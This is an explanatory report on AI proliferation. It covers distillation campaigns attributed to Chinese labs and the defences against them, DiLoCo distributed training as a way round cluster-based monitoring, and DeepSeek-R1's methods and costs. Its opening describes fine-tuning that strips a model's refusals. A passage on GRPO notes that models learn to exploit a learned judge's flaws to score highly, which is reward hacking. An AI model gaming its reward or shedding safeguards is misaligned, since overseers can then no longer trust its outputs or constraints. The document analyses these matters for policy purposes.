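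Further training can remove a model's safeguards by undoing its refusals, without needing to teach it anything new. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed this with Llama 2 in 2023, and the Financial Times tested it on open-weight models in May 2026. The resulting model is no more capable than before, so how much harm it can do depends on what it learned in the developer's original training run. Removing refusals from the 2023 Llama models gave users rather little ability to do harm, but the danger grows as open-weight models become more capable.

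### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

Developers who keep their weights private avoid both of these problems, but others can still distil their models. Since early 2025, American companies have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a growing scale.

OpenAI first raised the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House of Representatives' Select Committee on China. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of using new methods to get past OpenAI's defences. In the memo, as quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and hid their identity behind third-party services. DeepSeek did not immediately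 respond to Reuters.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed figures eleven days later. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) with Anthropic's Claude models. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of collecting another 28.8 million through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, names seven companies, the longest list so far.

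| Accused company | Anthropic's count, February 2026 | Anthropic's count, September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
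| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total | |

Even the smallest of these counts is larger than Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and Alibaba's is about 2,900 times larger. But the counts do not measure how much any company learned. They cover different periods and activities, and the June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the September one. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. It also says Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as the work of its own Kimi model, so some of that traffic served customers directly. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it less certain which exchanges belong to which company.

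Anthropic alleges that the main target was Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. This reasoning is more useful for training than the answer alone because it shows the steps that lead to the answer. Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought stolen conversations from resellers, and that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller and harvest its customers' conversations. If Anthropic is right about the secret forwarding, customers of DeepSeek and Moonshot were directly harmed, because their confidential data went to a foreign company without their knowledge.

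OpenAI published its own account on 30 September. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation". Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, summarised the charge against Moonshot more strongly, as "wide-scale distillation". According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning by more than 4,000 users, mostly on 24 and 25 July. It linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign, but wasn't sure that all the users belonged to a single group and said that the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

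In October, the technology news site The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to train their newest models. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, neither OpenAI nor the two Chinese companies had confirmed this, and nobody had published technical records to support it.

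### What the accused say, and what the evidence supports

Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, had publicly accused the company of distilling American models on a large scale. Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

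Alibaba had not responded to questions about the June accusation from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, who called the claim an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, and Anthropic added SenseTime to its list three months later, so he isn't a neutral witness.

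On 8 September, several American agencies issued an advisory that named six Chinese firms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese firms on this pretext. The ministry is right about the technique, as Anthropic and Toner both acknowledge, but the American companies object to fraudulent accounts and broken contracts, and pointing out that distillation is common doesn't answer that charge.

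Some Chinese researchers have published papers about training models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, and Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises the results. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. A 2025 paper by Alibaba researchers describes using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages. These projects are open and fairly small, and they provide little evidence about whether the covert campaigns took place.

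The evidence for the covert campaigns comes mainly from the accusers' own records. Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which it matched to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says other companies saw the same actors on their systems. Investigators of computer crime normally rely on such evidence, and a company is unlikely to invent it about several named rivals. However, outsiders cannot check it because the logs are private. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and has used the allegations to argue for export controls on chips.

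Some support comes from outside these companies. In August independent researchers described how they had recovered hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the weakness was real. The Stack's *Stolen valor* covers research from the same month that suggested Moonshot may have found a way to take reasoning from leading American models, and that also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A resemblance between outputs does not prove that one company trained on another's, because models can also resemble each other when they learn from similar public text, some of which other models wrote.

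It is harder still to show that distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models. The company cites its own research, in which distillation brought large improvements with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but gives no figures. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

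Toner told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies used distillation but that its importance was unclear. She thought it unlikely to be the main cause of their progress. Distillation supplies training data, but a developer still needs chips, a base model, engineers and a working training procedure. It can shorten or replace some stages of development but cannot copy a whole model. She warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come solely from theft, because Chinese scientists are "genuinely innovative". Sources in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs had contributed alongside distillation.

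Anthropic published its largest counts after Toner testified. They make it more plausible that distillation contributed substantially, but they don't undermine her point about the other stages. There is also one reported case of a Chinese company doing without distillation. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, writes that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred his researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If the report is accurate, ByteDance saw distillation as a way to save time and thought it could build models without it.

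Toner also described other ways American companies lose their secrets. In 2023 an intruder read OpenAI's internal messages and learned details of how the company develops its technology. In early 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets. Toner noted that a secret about a training method may fit into a single sentence.

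### Countermeasures up to autumn 2026

A company that sells access to a model has to keep answering its customers, so it tries to tell distillers apart from them. A single request rarely looks suspicious. In February Anthropic said it looked for the same narrow kind of request sent tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It built classifiers (programs that sort traffic automatically) to detect such patterns, shared warning signs with other laboratories and cloud companies, and tightened checks on the types of account that distillers most often abused.

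Banning accounts one at a time achieved little because the reselling services replaced them immediately. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. By September, Anthropic was trying to trace whole groups of accounts to one organisation before acting, and its systems could require suspicious users to prove their identity. It had also made Claude's outputs less useful for distillation by having Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Claude Fable 5.1 has further protections against attempts to expose the full reasoning.

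OpenAI made similar repairs after the July campaign. It closed a route that let one user recover reasoning from another user's session, added checks that withhold output that might reveal reasoning, and worked with outside providers to shut down accounts that had accessed its models through those providers. It stressed that nobody had broken its encryption or entered its databases. As of 30 September, it had yet to extend the same protections to copies of its models run by partner companies.

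IBTimes UK reports Anthropic's early estimate that the new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so a campaign that learned to avoid detection would also appear as a reduction. Some of the activity also seems to have moved elsewhere. Anthropic says that Zhipu stopped using Claude Fable after the model's safeguards degraded the results, then switched to an older Claude model and to another American laboratory's best model because their defences were weaker. The anonymous sources in the October reports gave the same reason for the interest in GPT-6 Astra.

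OpenAI faced a version of this problem when it delayed releasing GPT-2, because the delay lasted only as long as every other group cooperated. Distillers need just one strong teacher, so how well the defences work depends largely on the least protected leading model. Stricter defences also burden honest users, and Toner warned that many of the possible measures would wrongly flag legitimate activity and make the products less competitive. Hiding or summarising a model's reasoning also makes it harder for outside researchers to study how the model reaches its answers.

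### What withholding would have prevented

If Microsoft had kept LoRA secret, people with open weights would still have fine-tuned them. Alpaca is good evidence of this, because the Stanford group used ordinary fine-tuning for less than $100. Adapters and similar efficient methods were also already public. For a model as large as GPT-3, ordinary fine-tuning would need about fifteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and LoRA about five. Getting the ten extra chips would be harder for a student or a small clinic than for a military academy. Secrecy would therefore have mostly hindered hobbyists, universities and small firms, including the occasional hobbyist who wanted to remove a model's safeguards.

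Withholding a model's weights prevents outsiders from retraining it to remove its safeguards. ChatBIT could not have been built as described without Llama's weights, although its developers could have used another open model, which would have taken longer or produced a worse result. LoRA makes it cheaper to alter a model, but outsiders can use it this way only if the developer releases the weights. Once the weights are public, keeping a fine-tuning method secret offers very little protection.

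Nobody could realistically have kept distillation secret. Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil had already trained small models to imitate large collections of models in 2006, nine years before the Google paper. In the version that matters today, a developer saves a model's answers and trains another model on them, an idea simple enough that it would occur to almost any engineer who fine-tunes models. If the Google researchers had not published, the technique might have spread a little later, but it would almost certainly have been in wide use by the time there were language models worth distilling.

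Restricting access to a model's outputs can prevent distillation, but it is expensive. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, and resellers got around that restriction. By contrast, it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, its more powerful models that are not available to the general public. A developer that keeps its best model from the public is probably safe from large-scale distillation, but it gives up most of the model's potential revenue and public benefit. OpenAI took a middle course with GPT-3 by selling access while keeping the weights private. Distillation makes that approach less secure, because customers can use the answers they buy as training data.

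Distillation also shortens Heim and Pilz's critical period, the time before a dangerous capability spreads to irresponsible actors. The most worrying case is when a company distils a closed model into its own and publishes the weights. Other people can then fine-tune those weights for any purpose, and Anthropic argues that the original model's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled one. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 may be an early example. Anthropic accuses the company of trying to distil American models' hacking abilities before the release. According to Ruberry, Anthropic also warns that GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos at hacking. How much of that ability came from distillation is unknown, and Anthropic has not tied any particular attack to it.

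API countermeasures cannot interrupt the later steps of that sequence, because they protect only the models that a company runs itself. A developer can also download an open-weight model and use it as a teacher, generating training text on private machines where nobody can count the exchanges or ban the account.

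## DiLoCo: training one model across distant data centres

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) helps developers who can get enough chips but not all in one place, whereas fine-tuning and distillation help people who cannot afford to train a model from scratch. Google DeepMind published the method in November 2023. It cuts the traffic between machines several-hundredfold, so data centres in different countries can train one model together over ordinary internet connections. It doesn't reduce the compute a model needs, and may increase it.

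### Why ordinary training needs a fast network

A large training run often takes hundreds of thousands of small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and compute a gradient, a list of numbers measuring how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. The optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights.

To save time, developers usually copy the model onto several groups of chips and split each batch among the groups. Each group processes different text and so computes a different gradient. To keep the copies from diverging, the groups average their gradients at every step and all make the same adjustment. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips have to exchange updates several times per second.

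Data centres link their machines with special networks. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) puts the top speed of these networks at 3.2 terabits per second, compared with 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second between the distant sites used to train INTELLECT-1. Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters in the ordinary way, over connections that upload 60 megabits per second, would take about 5,000 years.

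### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, wanted to spare developers the difficulty of building and maintaining one huge cluster, since several smaller ones might be easier to find. Their method has two levels of optimisation. At the start of round t, each of k sites receives the same weights, θ(t−1), and has its own share of the data. The sites then do the following:

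1. Each site i trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimiser (AdamW, a version of Adam) and ends up with its own weights, θ_i(t).
2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones, and the sites average the differences: Δ(t) = (1/k) Σ_i [θ(t−1) − θ_i(t)].
3. A second, outer optimiser treats this average as if it were a gradient and applies it to the shared weights: θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ(t)).
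4. Every site receives θ(t) and the next round begins.

The simplest outer optimiser would subtract Δ(t), which amounts to averaging the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average difference is 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. With the paper's settings (a step size of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9), the usual formula gives a first step of 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.106. The new weight is 0.894, which is further from the starting value than either site moved it.

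For a model with 10 billion parameters, sending one 16-bit number (two bytes) per parameter takes 20 gigabytes. Ordinary training sends that much at every step, or 10,000 gigabytes over 500 steps. DiLoCo with H = 500 sends it once. On a connection of one gigabit per second, the ordinary run would spend about 22 hours sending data during those 500 steps, and DiLoCo less than three minutes. Common ways of averaging move about twice as much data in both cases, so the ratio stays the same. DiLoCo still sends its data in one burst. A 2025 version called Streaming DiLoCo instead sends the model in pieces while training continues.

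Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million parameters and eight workers, each a separate group of chips. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo scored 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of an ordinary run that used the same compute and data but communicated 500 times as often. When the researchers simulated bad connections by randomly discarding half of the workers' updates, perplexity rose by only 2.1 per cent.

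But a third run, which used the same compute in eight times as many consecutive steps, reached 14.72. DiLoCo took less time than this run but improved the model less for the same compute. Using more than eight workers brought little further improvement. The largest model in the tests had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the leading models of the time, and Douillard and colleagues said the method still had to be tested at larger scales.

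### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

Prime Intellect, a start-up that pools computing power from different owners, ran the first large test of DiLoCo outside Google. Eleven months after the DiLoCo paper was published, it began training INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. Thirty companies and individuals contributed servers with eight NVIDIA H100 chips each. Up to 14 servers worked at once, in up to eight data centres on three continents. The run took 42 days.

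Prime Intellect cautiously chose to synchronise every 100 steps rather than every 500, and sent 8-bit numbers to halve the 20 gigabytes. A hundred steps took 38 minutes. The exchange afterwards typically took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States, so the chips spent 96 per cent of their time computing. When the servers were spread across the world, it typically took 469 seconds, and the share fell to 83 per cent. The system handled most server departures well, but when four of twelve servers dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 per cent, between Meta's original LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters (35.1) and 13 billion (46.9). Prime Intellect published the weights, the data and its training software.

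The largest run of this kind reported so far appears to be the one in which the company Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) described it in March as the largest to date. By the formula C = 6ND, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and 1.5 times as much as GPT-3, a model that outsiders needed about two years to match.

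Covenant AI used SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo. Each participant sends only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each, and saves the remainder to add to later rounds. This shrinks each exchange more than 146-fold. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and took about 70 seconds to synchronise, so their chips were busy for 94.5 per cent of the time. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. A validator program tested whether each contribution improved the model, and a blockchain system rewarded useful ones. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with no more than 20 in any one round. Participants could share a building, so the number of sites may be smaller.

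Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, but it did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. The comparison is loose because the two models were trained on different data. Llama 2 is also a weak standard because it dates from 2023.

Some efficiency is lost while chips wait, and a model trained across separate sites also learns less from the same compute. Epoch AI cites later experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the trend continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as an ordinary one. Nobody has measured this loss for Covenant-72B. Measuring it would require training the same model again in a single data centre.

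In both runs, contributors needed powerful servers. Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which few individuals own. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, from the company Pluralis Research, that allows much smaller machines to take part. It splits the model into seven consecutive stages, so each contributor needs only enough memory for one stage. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run.

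| Run | Size and training text | Compute (6ND) | Participation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10²² FLOP | 30 contributors, up to eight data centres | Chips busy 83 per cent of the time worldwide |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | At least 70 participants | Chips busy 94.5 per cent of the time |
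| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 63 per cent as much text per unit of compute as an ordinary run |

Google has kept developing DiLoCo for its own data centres. In the original version, every site must finish its round before the next can start, so one broken machine can hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that avoids this delay by merging whatever updates have arrived. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, the system did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training. Models trained this way were about as good as conventionally trained ones at sizes up to 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) also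 reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of two to five gigabits per second.

### What happens to cluster monitoring

Many plans for overseeing AI assume that capable models come from large, visible clusters. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, explains that this makes it easy for a government to know whom to regulate, because few organisations can afford huge data centres and they are hard to hide. If many small clusters can do the work of a large one, the government has to keep track of far more places and owners.

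*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link their own data centres and communities that train models over the internet. Linked company data centres are of little concern for monitoring, because each site is still large and, as Epoch AI notes, dedicated fibre-optic cables connect them. The worry is about communities. A legal compute threshold still applies to a community's training run, since it counts the total compute wherever the chips are, but an authority that watches only large clusters may not know that the run is happening. (More efficient training weakens the threshold itself, which is a separate problem.)

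*The Closing Window* names distributed training as one of the main ways small, unmonitored clusters could produce a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but this would be harder and more intrusive. The paper's plan for restraining AI would also restrict research on distributed training. The three runs in the table were carried out openly. Their developers published reports on them, and Prime Intellect and Pluralis had public dashboards. The concern is therefore what later groups might do with the same methods.

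Such groups are far behind for now. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. It put the existing runs between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Covenant-72B falls within that range. Internet-based runs had grown about twentyfold per year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold per year, so internet-based runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held.

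Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training networks will reach the frontier this decade, because someone has to supply the chips. It compares them with two earlier networks and concludes that they could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, could at its peak have done a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could pay for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a leading model in 2025.

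Even a network that trails the frontier benefits from the access effect, so it may eventually train a dangerous model. Epoch AI expects such networks to limit which models a government can regulate through data centres. But Covenant-72B is only about as good as a model from 2023, and anyone who wants a model for a harmful purpose can already download a much stronger one.

### Who gains from the method

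Jaghouar and colleagues argue that open-source developers can match the leading companies only by pooling compute from around the world, and that leaving AI to a few companies and states creates its own risks of misuse. Pooling needs no expensive networks between sites and can use chips that would otherwise sit idle. The three runs show that strangers can train a sizeable model together. They are weaker evidence that people with little money can take part, because Pluralis-8B, the only model trained mostly on consumer hardware, was also the smallest.

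The leading companies may gain at least as much from DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites, although Epoch AI expects developers to enlarge single sites first. Google's newer version can also combine different generations of chips, so the company can still use older ones.

If Google had kept DiLoCo secret, outsiders would still have had most of its parts. In 2017 researchers had proposed training on separate devices and averaging the results, and by 2020 others had added Nesterov momentum to the averaging. But a large 2021 study of image models found that such methods worked poorly at scale. The DiLoCo paper gave outsiders a good reason to try again, along with settings that worked. Secrecy might have delayed Prime Intellect by a year or two, though this is a guess. It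 would not have stopped Pluralis or Nous Research, which also develops internet-based training, from working on other ways to reduce the traffic.

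## DeepSeek-R1: a reasoning model published with its training method

Google DeepMind published DiLoCo as a paper, without a finished model, whereas DeepSeek released strong models and described how it trained them. It did so from China, where American export controls restrict the supply of chips. The company was founded in 2023 and is based in Hangzhou. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, also created the hedge fund High-Flyer, which is reportedly DeepSeek's only funder, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

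### What DeepSeek released and kept back

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, along with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, a type of model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown its own reasoning model, o1, four months before R1 but had not explained its method in technical detail. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, calls R1 the first model to match o1 publicly.

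DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, and six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made the smaller models by distilling R1 into Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, the licence allows commercial use and the training of new models on R1's outputs.

DeepSeek published R1's training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In September 2025, Nature published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. DeepSeek added technical details and information about its data and safety tests in response to the reviewers' comments, and the supplement gave the cost of training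 R1 for the first time.

DeepSeek published the weights and the code for running the models, but neither the training code nor the full training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* notes that the company described V3's original training text only as 14.8 trillion tokens in Chinese and English. The later version of the R1 paper lists the kinds of questions DeepSeek used, including 26,000 mathematics questions and 17,000 programming problems, but does not supply the full set. Anyone who wants to repeat the work must therefore write the training code and collect the questions.

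### Using one-eighteenth of the model at a time

V3 is a mixture of experts, unlike GPT-3, which is a dense model. Many of V3's layers contain a large number of small, separate networks called experts. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains that, for each token, a router scores 256 of these experts and picks the best eight. Other, shared experts process every token. Each token uses 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, or about one in eighteen.

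The formula C = 6ND gives the approximate reduction in training compute if N counts only the active parameters. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, V3 needs about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same number of tokens. But the dense model would probably perform better, so the reduction for a given level of performance is less than eighteenfold. The design doesn't reduce memory use in the same way, because the next token may need any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes available on eight 80-gigabyte chips.

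Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Earlier designs added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing the top eight. After each training step, the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their output receives.

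DeepSeek further reduced the cost of training V3 by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. It also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that lets chips exchange data while they compute. This was especially useful because DeepSeek used NVIDIA's H800 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s but send data to other chips more slowly.

Much of this was already public. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixtures of experts in language models to Google's GShard in 2020 and notes that DeepSeek had described its own version in January 2024. V3's developers did claim to be the first to show that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model. The report was useful to other laboratories mainly as evidence that these techniques work together at scale.

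### Group relative policy optimisation

R1's ability to reason comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It had published this in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI showed o1. For each question, GRPO works as follows:

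1. The model writes a group of G different answers. For R1, G was 16.
2. A program scores each answer and gives it a reward, r_i.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group: A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).
4. Training adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

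Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The eight advantages, which add up to zero, are (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 for each correct answer and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one.

If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so rare successes have a stronger effect. If all eight were correct or all eight were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, and it works poorly on a model too weak to find any correct answers by chance.

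The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, also limits how quickly the model changes:

J = (1/G) Σ_i { min[ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i] − β D_i }

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the new weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clip function stops the objective from rewarding very large increases in a good answer's probability. In R1's first stage DeepSeek set ε to 10, so the cap applied only once the probability had reached eleven times its old value. Guo and colleagues found that a low cap discards the learning signal from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable. The last term, with β at 0.001, penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

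GRPO does not need a separate value model, also called a critic. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains one to predict the final reward of an unfinished answer, then uses these predictions to judge whether the answer turned out better than expected. GRPO instead compares each answer's reward with the group's average. A value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so dropping it saves a lot of memory. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO needs to hold two copies of the model in memory, while PPO needs three.

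A value model is also hard to train for long reasoning, because the reasoning model may later reject what it wrote at the start. Guo and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting, but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it needs less compute and less tuning. Part of the compute saving is lost because GRPO usually needs more answers to each question than PPO.

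DeepSeek scored mathematics by comparing each final answer with the known solution, and programming by running the code against tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that such problems suit reinforcement learning because their answers can be verified, whereas preferences about writing are subjective. DeepSeek avoided using a learned model as the judge for these problems because it had found that, in large runs, models learn to exploit such a judge's flaws and earn high scores for bad answers.

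R1-Zero learned to reason from this procedure alone, without worked examples. It trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and late in training it often wrote "wait" and went back over its work. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

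To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages. It fine-tuned V3's base model on a few thousand readable examples, applied GRPO, and used the resulting model to help build about 800,000 examples for another round of fine-tuning. A second round of GRPO included rewards for helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, up from R1-Zero's 24.7. It was only slightly better than R1-Zero at mathematics, with 79.8 per cent on AIME, so R1-Zero's simpler training had already produced most of the mathematical ability.

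### What the training cost

DeepSeek reported its costs in chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3, final fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
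| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

Headlines in September 2025 put the cost of R1 at about $300,000. That covers only the last three stages of training, which depended on V3 and account for 5 per cent of the total. The full $5.87 million covers only the rental value of the chips during successful runs. According to the V3 report, it excludes earlier research and experiments, and Ball adds that it also leaves out buying the chips, building a data centre and hiring staff. Before training R1, DeepSeek also tested its reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model, using other chips.

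SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate, and that the company had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek has not confirmed this, and the summary in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates* gives the server cost as $1.3 billion. The estimates include equipment that High-Flyer used for trading, so they overstate the cost of V3 and R1, while $5.87 million understates it. Cottier estimated that the total computing for GPT-3 was four times that of its final training run. At that ratio, DeepSeek's computing would have cost about $24 million, but nobody outside the company knows the real figure.

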